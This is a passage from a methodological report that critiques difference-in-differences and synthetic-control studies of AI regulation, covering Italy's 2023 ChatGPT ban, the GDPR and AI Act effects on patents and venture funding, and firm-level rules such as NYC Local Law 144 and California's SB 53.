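A portfolio that bought exposed Italian companies and sold unexposed ones lost 1.5 per cent in the three days after the announcement and 5.5 per cent over the whole ban. Almost three quarters of the loss came after those three days, when other news could have moved prices too, which makes that part harder to attribute to the ban. The researchers think investors took time to understand the ban. They also found no notable recovery in the two months after ChatGPT returned, which they attribute to lasting doubts about regulation.

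Four weeks of lost profit would not explain a fall in share value this large. If investors value a company at 15 times its annual profit, losing all its profit for four weeks would cut its value by only about 0.5 per cent. Either the ban changed what investors expected for years ahead, or something else was pushing these share prices down.

The placebo test gives another reason for caution. It repeats the analysis for August 2022, when the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italy's debt, an event with no particular link to AI. As hoped, exposed industries did not underperform significantly. But the Italian companies that mentioned AI most often in calls with investors did 9.6 points better over four days, with a standard error of 2.0. The table gives an identical figure for small companies, so one of the two may be a misprint. If the figure is right, groups of Italian companies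 can diverge by as much as the headline estimate without any ban.

Another comparison is between financial analysts in Italy, who lost access to ChatGPT, and analysts abroad who covered the same Italian companies and kept access. During the ban, the chance that the Italian group issued a forecast for a given company fell by 10.9 percentage points relative to the foreign group, with a standard error of 5.0. Bad news about a company can't explain the drop, because it reaches both groups. An event that affected only analysts in Italy could explain it, such as the Liberation Day holiday on 25 April.

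The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), focuses on the analysts. It adds evidence from AI-text detectors that analysts in Italy used less AI during the ban, and reports that their forecasts became less accurate. Its abstract does not mention the 9 per cent figure.

### Programmers' output

Share prices reflect what investors expect. The other large group of studies measures work directly, using data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. GitHub records the time of every public action.

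Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used DiD to compare 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France between the last Monday and Tuesday before the ban and the first Monday and Tuesday under it. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a finished version of some software on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points (standard error 0.5), about half the average of 2.4 per cent. The drop had disappeared by the following days.

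That result is the only one of 16 estimates, covering four outcomes, two groups of users and two periods, that is significant at the 5 per cent level. Total activity and two broader measures of output did not change significantly, and users without an organisation showed no significant effect on any outcome. If the ban had done nothing and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant estimate would be 56 per cent. However, releases were the researchers' preferred measure, which counts in their favour.

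*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaces the first version and reaches different conclusions. It expands the sample to 36,358 users, adds Spain as a control country, and compares the four working days from 27 March with the four from 3 April. The ban had no significant effect on overall output, though users closed fewer issues (tickets that record bugs and requests). For users who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, the chance of producing any output on a given day rose by 1.9 percentage points from an average of 23.4 per cent, with a standard error of 1.1. Project owners also accepted more of their code. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing less experienced programmers down.

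The later version tests this more thoroughly than the first. Dropping any one control country makes little difference, including Spain, where the Thursday before Easter is a public holiday in most of the country. After a correction for the number of outcomes tested, the rise in accepted code is still clearly significant, but the p-value for output is 0.18.

The two placebo weeks are more troubling than the paper suggests. In the week before Easter 2022, when there was no ban, the same method shows a 1.6-point rise in output for less experienced Italians, close to the 1.9 points of 2023, though the smaller sample makes the estimate noisy. The other placebo test treats the ban as if it had begun a week early. Accepted code then falls by 0.6 points for less experienced users, and by a statistically significant 0.7 points for all users. That week is also the baseline for the real estimate, a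 rise of 1.2 points for less experienced users, so up to half of that rise could be a return to normal after an unusually low week.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal over a longer period, from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. They matched Italian users with similar users abroad and adjusted for the number of working days in each country. The number of new projects, code changes and proposed changes fell by 6.4 per cent during the ban, and by 15.2 per cent among the newest quarter of users. Activity then returned to its earlier level, as expected if the ban caused the drop.

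Italian activity was already slipping, however. The weekly estimates measure Italy against the controls, with the last week before the ban set to 1.

| Weeks | Average relative activity in Italy |
|---|---|
| Eight to five weeks before the ban | 1.04 |
| Last four weeks before the ban | 0.99 |
| Four weeks of the ban | 0.95 |
| Four weeks after it | 1.01 |

None of the estimates for individual weeks before the ban differs significantly from 1, so the study passes the usual test for parallel trends. But if we use only the last four weeks as the baseline, the estimated effect shrinks from about 6.4 to 4 per cent.

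Rambachan and Roth's bounds lead to a similar conclusion. The largest week-to-week change before the ban was 0.053, and activity in the first week of the ban was 0.079 below its baseline. The finding of a decline in that week holds if the departure from parallel trends is up to 1.5 times that largest earlier change. By the fourth week, departures have had longer to accumulate, and the finding holds only if they grow each week by up to about 0.35 times the largest earlier change. Accounting for sampling error would lower both multiples.

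They also report that access to ChatGPT raises "knowledge sharing", such as reviewing other people's code, by 9.6 per cent, but this finding is harder to interpret. The figure compares the weeks after the ban with the weeks before it, and Italians had ChatGPT in both periods. During the ban, knowledge sharing fell by an insignificant 2.8 per cent. They suggest that ChatGPT's return freed time that programmers spent helping others, but this doesn't explain why programmers weren't doing so before the ban.

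### Searches for a way round the ban

Users could get around the ban with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky looked for signs of this in daily national data on Google searches for VPNs and on the use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. They applied a version of synthetic control to data from 25 EU countries, covering 15 working days before the ban and five during it.

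On 3 April, the first working day of the ban, the Italian search index was 52 points above its estimated counterfactual, and the gap averaged 21 points over the week. Google scales each country's figures to that country's own peak, so a 52-point gap is not a 52 per cent rise in searches. Use of Tor's "bridges", unlisted entry points that are harder for firewalls to identify, rose by about 9 per cent (p = 0.039), while use of its ordinary entry points barely changed.

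Synthetic control suited this question because there is only one figure per country per day, and the analyst can't know in advance which countries' searches move like Italy's. With 24 donors and 15 earlier days, there are too few periods to determine ordinary donor weights. The version that Kreitmeir and Raschky used avoids this problem. It estimates a few patterns common to the donors, then uses Italy's earlier days to work out how strongly Italy follows each one. (For the search data it allowed only for common daily changes, so there it was close to a DiD.)

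The GitHub studies, by contrast, had thousands of users but only two or three control countries. Four days of data before the ban were too few to tell which mixture of Austria, France and Spain best resembled Italy, because a single slow day would change the synthetic control weights. DiD needs no fitted weights, and its parallel-trends assumption is less likely to fail over a single week. An event during that week could still bias the estimate, and the ban's first week was the one before Easter.

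### One country, many firms

All these studies have a single treated country, so even a sample of 88,022 programmers can't show how much Italy would have diverged from its neighbours that month without the ban. Bertomeu and colleagues use standard errors that treat companies as independent in their return regressions, and both GitHub teams cluster by user. Neither approach accounts for shocks common to all of Italy, a problem clustered errors have with any single adopter.

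We can work out how large such shocks would have to be to change the conclusions. For share prices, the estimate is −9.2 with a standard error of 3.0. It would no longer be significant at the 5 per cent level if the gap between exposed and unexposed companies in Italy also varied from month to month, relative to the gap elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points. For the 6.4 per cent fall in programmers' output, a standard deviation of about 2.5 per cent would have the same effect. Neither figure seems implausible, given the Moody's placebo and Italy's slide before the ban.

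Comparing exposed with unexposed companies inside Italy largely removes the effect of a change in Italian interest rates or a fall in the whole Milan market, as long as it affects both groups equally. It doesn't remove the effect of bad news for Italian technology companies. The regressions weight companies by market value, so one large company can dominate its group. If a company had 30 per cent of the exposed group's weight and fell by 10 per cent for unrelated reasons, the group's return would fall by 3 percentage points.

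The GitHub studies report statistically significant effects with opposite signs, which shows how the missing shocks and other choices can affect estimates. Bonabi and colleagues estimate that activity in Italy fell by 7.9 per cent in the first week of the ban, with a standard error of about 3. For four working days of the same week, Kreitmeir and Raschky estimate that the chance of any output rose by 1.2 percentage points, or 5 per cent of its average, with a standard error of 0.4. Their estimate does not include separate time trends. With trends, it is 0.6 points and statistically insignificant.

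Bonabi's team counted contributions, while Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether a user contributed at all on a given day, so a few very active programmers matter more in the first measure. The studies also used different control countries, samples and definitions of inexperience, and the different definitions may explain part of their conflicting results for beginners. Since the estimated effect for the same week in Italy is a rise or a fall depending on such choices, neither study's standard error is a good guide to how uncertain we should be.

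| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 8,193 | 36,358 | 88,022 |
| Treated countries | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Control countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Time before the ban | 2 days | 4 days | 8 weeks |
| Output during the ban | Releases down by half for two days | No clear change overall, up for less experienced users | Down 6.4%, most for new users |
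| Smallest possible placebo p-value | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The last row gives the smallest p-value a placebo test could produce if the analyst reassigned the ban to each control country in turn. None of these designs could reach 0.05. Adding control countries would lower the minimum, and GitHub has users in all of them. The VPN study, with 24 donors, could reach 0.04, and its main result is a jump in searches on the first working day of the ban that fades within days. That makes it the most convincing finding about the ban, although it concerns people's searches rather than firms' output.

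*The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews* (Gu and Spann, 2025) uses the same four weeks to study how many reviews people write. If researchers test enough outcomes using the same ban, some will look significant because of whatever else happened in Italy that April, and no single team can correct for this.

### Would a lasting rule have the same effect?

The ban took a tool away, whereas most AI laws let firms keep their tools and add duties. The losses from a month without ChatGPT are therefore a poor guide to the cost of, for example, the notices and human reviews in Colorado's new law. At most, the ban gives a rough idea of what firms would lose at first if they gave up a tool rather than comply.

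Even for a rule that did remove a tool, estimates from the ban could be too high or too low. Programmers had no chance to prepare, so the estimates include the time they spent looking for a way round the ban. With a year's notice, they might have switched to another tool with little disruption. But people widely expected ChatGPT to return, so firms had little reason to change whom they hired, what they invested in or where they operated, and those slower responses are what an analyst of a lasting law most wants to measure. Bertomeu and colleagues similarly point out that if investors expected a short ban, the estimate based on share prices understates the damage from a long one.

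Circumventing the ban also reduces its measured effect. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many employers forbid VPNs on company devices, so some staff could get round the ban more easily than others. Their finding probably applies to other attempts to block an online service, but much less to a compliance rule, since a VPN does not free an employer from a duty to explain its decisions. ChatGPT has also changed. In one test they cite, 52 per cent of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong. Today's coding tools are far better, so a ban now would probably affect programmers differently.

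To get the service restored, OpenAI introduced age checks and a right to object, which are closer to a compliance rule than the ban was. The Garante announced these as new rights for European users, not just Italians. If they also applied in the control countries, comparisons between Italy and its neighbours can't measure their effect.

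## What do the methods say about EU rules?

EU rules last for years, unlike Italy's four-week ban, so in principle researchers can use them to study whether regulation changes what firms invent, fund and launch. In the London School of Economics discussion paper *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) apply a before-and-after comparison and synthetic control to the same patent database. They conclude that EU regulation did not suppress innovation. Their results are consistent with that conclusion, but also with a moderate loss, especially for the AI Act. The evidence of harm is stronger for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and comes from venture funding rather than patents.

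### One patent database, two methods

The database contains 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office. For the AI Act, Tomić and Dragičević count about 102,000 "core AI" patents, which are classified under neural networks, knowledge systems or machine learning. For the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, they count about 120,000 patents on computer security and cryptography, where privacy technology is concentrated.

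The before-and-after comparison measures growth from the average number of patents in a window before each law to the average in a window after it, then subtracts American growth from EU growth. This is a DiD in percentage growth with one main donor. The synthetic control uses the EU's share of patents as the outcome and eleven other countries as donors.

| | AI Act, dated to 2021 | GDPR, dated to 2018 |
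|---|---|---|
| Years compared | 2016–20 and 2021 | 2015–17 and 2019–22 |
| Growth in EU patents | +97.9% | +22.6% |
| Growth in US patents | +78.6% | +47.4% |
| Growth in the rest of the world | +102.3% | +40.4% |
| EU growth minus US growth | +19.3 points | −24.8 points |
| Synthetic EU | US 0.50, UK 0.22, South Korea 0.19, Switzerland 0.10 | US 0.70, Japan 0.30 |
| Synthetic control estimate | +3.8 points of patent share | −4.6 points of patent share |
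| Placebo rank and p-value | 7 of 12, p = 0.583 | 3 of 12, p = 0.25 |

The two methods agree on the sign for both laws, but this is weak confirmation because the US is the largest donor in every comparison. The sizes can't be compared because one method measures growth in counts and the other measures shares. The share appears to be the EU's portion of the world's patents in a field, since privacy patents are under 3 per cent of the whole database and a fall of 4.6 points could hardly be a fall in their share of Europe's own patents. If the EU filed 25 per cent of the world's AI patents before 2021, the US 35 per cent and everyone else 40 per cent, the growth rates in the table would raise the EU's share to only 25.6 per cent, even though its patents grew 19 points faster than those of the US.

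Using shares of a world total also creates a spillover, because any share the EU loses must go to other countries. If a rule lowered the EU's share by 1 point and the US gained half of that, a synthetic EU with a 50% weight on the US would rise by 0.25 points. The estimated effect would then be −1.25 points instead of −1.

### What one year of AI patents can show

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its first obligations did not apply until February 2025. Tomić and Dragičević date the Act to the proposal, and 2021 is the only year they treat as after the law, although they count AI patents up to 2022 elsewhere in the paper. The research behind many of the 2021 patent applications must have begun before the proposal. At best, the estimate shows how inventors reacted to a draft in its first eight months.

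The growth gap of 19.3 points could come entirely from AI patents already growing faster in the EU than in the US before the proposal, with no reaction to it. The parallel trends assumption rules out such a difference in trends. If patents had grown by a steady 28 per cent a year in the EU and 23 per cent a year in the US from 2016 to 2021, comparing 2021 with the average of the five earlier years would give almost exactly the figures in the table.

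The sign of the estimated effect also depends on the comparison group. The EU had about 11 per cent more AI patents than expected based on US growth, but about 2 per cent fewer than expected based on growth in the rest of the world. Since the choice of comparison alone changes the estimate by 13 percentage points, the data can't rule out that the proposal reduced Europe's AI patents by a tenth. A collapse is implausible, though, because the EU's AI patents nearly doubled.

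Synthetic control fit the EU poorly in a study of the Green Deal, the climate programme that the EU announced in December 2019, even though the method is supposed to choose the comparison more carefully. The EU already filed a larger share of green patents than any donor, so the method put all the weight on the US and still missed by 0.122 in a typical year before the programme. If that figure is a fraction, the miss was 12.2 percentage points, almost as large as the estimated "effect" of 12.4 points. The study rightly treats this as an old gap that can't be read as an effect. Subtracting the gap first, as SCD does, would have left an estimate close to zero.

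The same check applies to the AI Act study, which describes its fit as adequate. The typical miss before 2021 was 0.050, or 5 points on the same reading, which is larger than the estimated effect of 3.8 points. For California's tobacco programme, the typical miss was under 2 packs and the effect was nearly 20.

The placebo test adds little. Six of the eleven donors had a more extreme estimate than the EU's, which gives the p-value of 0.583. With eleven donors, the p-value can't fall below 1/12, or 0.083, so the result would not have been significant at the 5 per cent level even if the proposal had eliminated a third of Europe's AI patents. The test is therefore not evidence that the proposal didn't suppress patenting. Eleven donors also need eleven or twelve annual periods before the law, but the boom in deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, began around 2012, which leaves nine comparable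 years.

The donors may have reacted to the law too. The study counts only applications to the European office, so an American patent appears only if its owner wants protection in Europe. If the AI Act made Europe a less attractive market, American companies would file fewer applications there, patenting would fall in the synthetic EU as well as the real one, and the estimate would understate the loss. Companies outside the EU do pay attention to the law. According to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, nearly half of the companies that cite the Act in their disclosures have headquarters outside the EU, most often in the US.

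*Measuring artificial intelligence* (2022) compares four ways of identifying AI patents and shows that conclusions about the technology's growth and breadth depend on the choice. The core-AI codes cover general techniques, but many of the Act's heaviest duties fall on applications, such as software that ranks job candidates. Patents on that software may well carry a different code, so a fall in their number could leave the core-AI count unchanged.

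### The privacy patents

Both methods estimate a loss from the GDPR. In the difference-in-differences comparison, EU privacy patents grew 24.8 points less than American ones, which left the EU with about 17 per cent fewer than if it had matched US growth. Synthetic control estimates a loss of 4.6 points of patent share, but with a p-value of 0.25 this is far from statistically significant. Tomić and Dragičević think the GDPR is the best case for separating the effect of regulation from that of subsidies, because the EU adopted it without a matching industrial policy but paired the AI Act with large funds for chips and research.

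A second comparison uses only "high-quality" patents, and the result reverses. These patents grew by 70.9 per cent in the EU and 44.2 per cent in the US. But the filter selects patents with applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three, so it counts a team spread across Munich, Vienna and Prague but not one spread across Boston, Seattle and Austin. The EU has long funded research that crosses its internal borders, so the reversal may reflect a rise in European collaboration rather than in quality.

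Their own checks also raise a concern about parallel trends for the GDPR and suggest that it affected green patents (t = 2.29), which it had no obvious reason to affect. Two of the eleven donors, the UK and Norway, applied the GDPR themselves, so they can't serve as placebos. Dropping them would raise the smallest possible p-value to 0.10.

Privacy patents are also an odd outcome for this question. A company facing strict privacy rules has more reason to buy encryption and access controls, so the GDPR could increase privacy patents while hurting businesses that depend on personal data. A rise or fall in these patents therefore would not show whether the law held back data-driven products.

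### Does the other evidence agree?

Tomić and Dragičević acknowledge most of the limits of the synthetic control, and say that one year of data prevents stronger claims about the AI Act. They don't rely on the method alone, and argue that several independent kinds of evidence agree: patent counts, spending on research and development (R&D), and a breakdown of why Europe spends less on R&D than America.

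The R&D figures agree with the patent result less than the paper suggests. Between 2018–20 and 2021–23, R&D rose from 2.13 to 2.22 per cent of GDP in the EU, an increase of 4.4 per cent, and from 3.21 to 3.55 per cent in the US, an increase of 10.5 per cent. Applying the paper's patent DiD to these figures would give a loss of 6.1 points for the EU, compared with a gain of 19.3 points for AI patents. The paper avoids this reading by pointing out that EU spending did not fall and that the gap with the US had been widening gradually since 2005 without speeding up at any of the three dates. But the first point compares EU spending with its own past, not with what it would have been without the rules.

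The second point doesn't fit their own numbers. They put the gap at 0.82 per cent of GDP in 2005 and 1.40 in 2023. Their table implies a gap of 0.80 in 2015–17 and 1.22 in 2019–22. So the gap hardly moved for a decade, then widened sharply around the time the GDPR took effect. The GDPR wasn't necessarily responsible, since a few American technology companies raised their research budgets enormously in those years. But an analyst who allows for that explanation also has to allow that faster European growth before 2021 could explain the whole gain in the patent data.

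In the breakdown, regulation accounts for 1.7 per cent of the difference in R&D between the EU and the US, with a confidence interval from −4.0 to 9.7 per cent. The measure of regulation is an OECD index of product-market rules, such as barriers to starting a business. The index is a reasonable measure of how hard it is to compete in a country, but it wasn't designed to capture the burden of a privacy law, let alone an AI law that had not yet taken effect.

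Another regression includes both the date of each law and a running count of EU policy documents on the same subject. For AI patents, the count is strongly positive and the AI Act's coefficient is −0.769 in logs, with a t-statistic of 1.38. The paper concludes that firms respond more to the gradual build-up of policy than to the law itself. The coefficient implies 54 per cent fewer patents, but the confidence interval runs from 84 per cent fewer to 38 per cent more, so the estimate is too imprecise to show much about the Act's effect. The count can also only go up, and AI patents were rising quickly for other reasons in the same years. If firms did react to earlier documents, the years before 2021 were already affected by the policy and can't serve as an untreated baseline.

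So the evidence supports a narrower claim than the study's. EU patenting and research kept growing after all three packages, so the laws did not bring European innovation to a halt. But the study provides almost no evidence on whether growth would have been faster without the laws, which is the question that requires a counterfactual.

### Other estimates of the AI Act's effect

Most other research also dates the Act to its announcement, for lack of an alternative, and finds little effect. *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) examined six years of approvals and patents for AI-enabled medical devices. It found no sustained, statistically significant change after the announcement, although averages in its OECD data differed between EU and non-EU countries. A large early reaction would have been surprising, because manufacturers of these devices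 already faced strict product law and the Act's rules for high-risk AI built into products will not apply until August 2028.

Share prices can react immediately to an expected law. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an IMF working paper, examines stock returns around the April 2021 proposal. Companies that combined a deeper presence in the EU with faster AI hiring earned higher returns, and the pattern was stronger for high-risk AI. The paper interprets this as a sign that experience with EU rules became more valuable. But the result only compares companies, so it does not show whether the industry as a whole gained or lost value. The same pattern would appear if the proposal had cost established European operators 1 per cent of their value and everyone else 3 per cent.

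Companies complain about EU rules most over product launches. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of the releases in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK. The researchers attribute 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law and the question of whether companies may train on personal data. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any of the cases, but they note that its rules for general-purpose models covered only the last ten months of the data and were not yet enforceable.

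The 4-point difference between the EU and the UK, which kept the GDPR but has no AI Act, is a poor estimate of the Act's effect. It covers eight years, most of them before the Act, and the researchers think it reflects more aggressive enforcement of data protection law in the EU and slower guidance. A proper DiD would compare the two markets before and after August 2025, but in the first five months of 2026 neither had a delay for any publicly released model. If the preceding months were similar, the EU's rate fell from a higher level to zero, and the DiD estimate would imply that the AI Act sped up launches. Delays had already been becoming rarer, perhaps because companies had learned how to comply, and two rates that start at different levels and both reach zero cannot follow parallel trends.

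The attributions, which the researchers call tentative, come from public sources, including the companies' own explanations. A company short of computing power may prefer to blame the regulator.

Surveys collect answers directly from firms but usually have no data from before a regulation. Semafor's *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* describes a survey by a trade group, The App Association, in which nearly 60 per cent of small European technology firms reported that regulation had delayed their products, against 44 per cent of American ones. A DiD would need the gap from before the regulation as well, because European firms may have reported more delays than American firms for years. The respondents were also answering about regulation in general, not AI rules specifically.

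Funding and hiring are doubtful outcomes in Europe for the same reasons as in the US, and European data have further problems. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports that IT infrastructure took 65 per cent of European AI venture capital in 2025. Most of that comes from one combination of investor and country, and infrastructure's share within the EU's 27 member states is 28 per cent. A single row of data could therefore produce a boom or a slump in measured European AI funding.

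In the same paper's hiring series, the choice of date changes the sign of the estimated effect. The median of a published AI hiring index across 27 countries averaged 2.7 in 2018–20, −3.5 in 2021–23 and 7.4 in 2024–25. A before-and-after comparison dated to the 2021 proposal would suggest that the AI Act cut the index by about 6 points. A comparison dated to 2024, when the Act entered into force, would suggest that it raised the index by about 11 points. Neither comparison accounts for the technology slump of 2022 or the boom that followed ChatGPT, which reached countries with and without an AI law.

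Adding a single comparison country helps only a little. In a thesis on regulation and the business use of AI, Ion (2025) uses DiD to compare AI adoption in France and the UK. With only two countries, the smallest possible placebo p-value is 0.5.

### Venture funding after the GDPR

Researchers have studied the GDPR for longer, using data from after it took effect. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared EU startups with American ones and found that investment in the EU fell after May 2018. In the version published in *Marketing Science*, they also used the rest of the world as a comparison, according to a summary by INFORMS, the journal's publisher.

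A follow-up paper examines who stopped investing, and its design and results have changed between versions. The April 2025 version, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), used an ordinary DiD. The latest version (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) uses a triple difference, and one of its four authors is new.

| | April 2025 version | Latest version |
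|---|---|---|
| Comparison | EU and US startups, before and after May 2018 | More and less data-exposed industries, in Europe and the US, around the GDPR's introduction |
| Outcome | Monthly deals in EU startups led by US investors | Financing rounds with US investors and no EU investor |
| Estimate | −20.6% in deals, −13.2% in money | −19.2% in exposed European industries |

The two headline numbers measure different things, so the later one does not replicate the earlier one, though it may appear to. The earlier one covers all European startups whose lead investor was American. The later one covers funding rounds with American investors and no European ones in data-heavy industries, relative to rounds in less exposed industries and to the same difference in the US.

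The change of design addresses a weakness of a plain DiD between Europe and America. The estimated effect of the GDPR in such a comparison includes the effect of anything else that reduced American investors' interest in Europe in 2018 and 2019, such as uncertainty over Brexit. The triple difference removes the effect of that uncertainty if it was equal for data-heavy and other startups. The earlier version's results were in the same direction, with the fall in deals with investors from across the Atlantic over 10 percentage points larger for data-related startups than for others, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's privacy gamble is costing billions in lost tech investment*.

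The triple difference assumes that, without the GDPR, the investment gap between data-heavy and other industries would have changed by the same amount in Europe and the United States. That is debatable, because American investors were investing heavily in software at home during this period. The less exposed European industries were also subject to the GDPR, since almost any company has customer or staff records. If the law put investors off those industries too, the triple difference subtracts that loss and understates the total effect, as with the uncovered firms in the Italian economic zone.

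American startups may have been affected too. Investors who gave up on a European deal could have put the money into an American one, and the method would then count it twice, as a loss in Europe and as growth in the comparison group. US investors make several times as many deals at home as in Europe, so this bias is probably small. Established American companies may also have gained from the law. Cao and Kretschmer (2026) found in *Regulation as opportunity* that large American credit and payment companies with higher market shares in Europe had larger increases in revenue after the GDPR. If anything similar happened among startups, the US is a poor stand-in for a Europe without the GDPR, and the estimated loss is too large.

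The 19.2 per cent figure is also not the fall in European startup funding. In the April 2025 version, deals that combined EU and US investors became more common, mostly because Americans joined rounds that Europeans led, and this offset part of the retreat. Deals by EU investors fell by 13.0 per cent and their amounts by 4.5 per cent. Neither fall was statistically significant, but the 13 per cent estimate is still compatible with a substantial loss. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary of the earlier version, reports that Europe lost about $1.6 billion a year in American investment and that the retreat eased over time. It also discloses that two of the authors had support from the Data Catalyst Institute.

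The earlier version draws on 97,717 deals in 24 EU countries and the US, but all the EU countries came under the GDPR on the same day, so the study again has only one adopter. The triple difference helps more than the sample size does, because any other cause would have to affect data-heavy startups in Europe specifically.

### What a privacy law can teach about AI rules

The GDPR already regulates AI in part. The Italian authority that ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data was a data protection regulator, and GovAI's researchers trace most of the late launches to data protection law. The GDPR will affect AI companies whatever the AI Act does, so adding an estimate of its effect to a forecast for the AI Act would count that effect twice.

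The mechanism behind the GDPR's effect on investment may carry over to the AI Act better than the estimated size of that effect. Jia and colleagues argue that investors pulled back because nobody knew which products complied. Courts had not tested the GDPR's broad principles, and the large platforms on which startups relied announced their own plans only around the starting date. Distant investors found this uncertainty hardest to assess, so they retreated or took local partners. The AI Act has similarly broad requirements, and the EU has already moved the dates for its high-risk rules, which are good reasons to expect the same reaction. If the retreat eased after the GDPR because investors learned what compliance meant, postponing the AI rules may prolong the uncertainty.

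The GDPR applies to almost every company that handles Europeans' personal data, while the AI Act places its heaviest duties on a narrower group, mainly high-risk systems and the most capable general-purpose models. Suppose one AI startup in ten sells a high-risk system, and the Act reduces American investment in those startups by the same 19.2 per cent. Investment in all AI startups would fall by 1.9 per cent, too little to detect by comparing national totals when a few large deals dominate the data. Comparing high-risk with other AI startups, in Europe and elsewhere, would have a better chance of detecting the effect, provided that the analyst classifies startups by what they sold before the law.

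A study of the EU rules would also have to wait for data. The venture study had 19 months of data after the GDPR took effect, long enough to see the first reaction begin to fade. The high-risk rules for stand-alone systems start in December 2027, so a study with the same span could not be done before the summer of 2029.

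## Can either method measure a rule or safety policy that only a few firms adopt?

Neither DiD nor SCD has yet given a credible estimate of the effect of a rule or safety policy that only a few firms adopt. Unlike EU rules, which apply to a whole bloc, some AI rules bind only certain firms, and some developers have adopted safety policies that no law required. In these cases the treated unit is a firm, and the donor pool consists of firms without the rule or policy. No published study appears to have used either method, or any other quasi-experimental design, to estimate the effects of hiring audits or developers' safety policies. Existing research mostly counts which firms complied.

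### Who adopts, and what goes on record

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Employers must post a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The audit's main figures are impact ratios, which divide each group's selection rate by the highest rate for any group. A tool that advances 60 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women gives women a ratio of 0.75. By a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

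California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", those that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a transparency report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments.

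New York State enacted its RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, as Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reports. It binds only developers above both thresholds and gives them 72 hours to report an incident, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* (2026). The act starts in January 2027, according to the compliance vendor GLACIS (2026).

Voluntary frontier safety policies are developers' own versions of such frameworks. They usually name capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as the ability to help make biological weapons, and the safeguards the company promises to add if a model reaches them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish one by February 2025.

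| Rule or policy | What goes on record | Is there a similar record for non-adopters? |
|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Audit summaries and notices on employers' websites | No |
| SB 53 | Frameworks, transparency reports, and yearly incident totals from 2027 | Only what developers publish by choice |
| RAISE Act | Frameworks, transparency reports, and incident reports to the state | Only what developers publish by choice |
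| Voluntary policies | Safety test results that developers choose to publish, and release dates | Release dates, and some test results |

### No developer resembles the largest ones

Suppose one large developer adopts a safety policy at the start of 2024, and the outcome is the number of staff who test its models for safety. In this invented example, the policy has no effect.

| Safety testing staff | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
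|---|---|---|---|
| Adopter | 160 | 240 | 360 |
| Developer P | 32 | 48 | 72 |
| Developer Q | 16 | 20 | 25 |

Ordinary synthetic control puts all its weight on P, the larger donor, and estimates an effect of 360 − 72 = +288. SCD first subtracts each firm's 2023 level. It also puts all its weight on P, which added 24 staff in 2024 while the adopter added 120, so it estimates an effect of +96. DiD with equal weights gives +105.5. Subtracting the 2023 gap in staff levels removes most of the error. The rest arises because the adopter grew by 50 per cent from a base five times as large as P's, and no weighted average of P and Q can add 120 people in a year.

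Logs help here because P grew by 50 per cent, as the adopter did. In logs, SCD estimates an effect of exactly zero, while DiD estimates about 10 per cent because it gives half the weight to Q, which grew more slowly. SCD therefore has the advantage if some non-adopter grows as fast as the adopter.

If P adopts a similar policy in the same year, only Q remains as a donor, and both methods in logs give an effect of 20 per cent. An analyst of the real policies is in roughly this position, because the companies most like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind either adopted similar policies within months of them or promised to at the Seoul summit. With so few firms left for comparison, a placebo test could hardly reach significance, whatever the policy's effect.

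SB 53 then removed the comparison group among large developers. Since January 2026 it has required every large developer it covers to publish a framework, so those that had none became adopters too. The law changed less for the others, since California's legislature found that the major developers had already published frameworks voluntarily. An estimate of SB 53's effect on them could only measure what the law added, such as its ban on false statements about following the framework. The RAISE Act will add even less. It covers nearly the same companies, and differs from SB 53 mainly in its shorter reporting deadline and its maximum fine for repeat violations, which is $3 million compared with $1 million in California. Illinois now has a law for frontier developers as well, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

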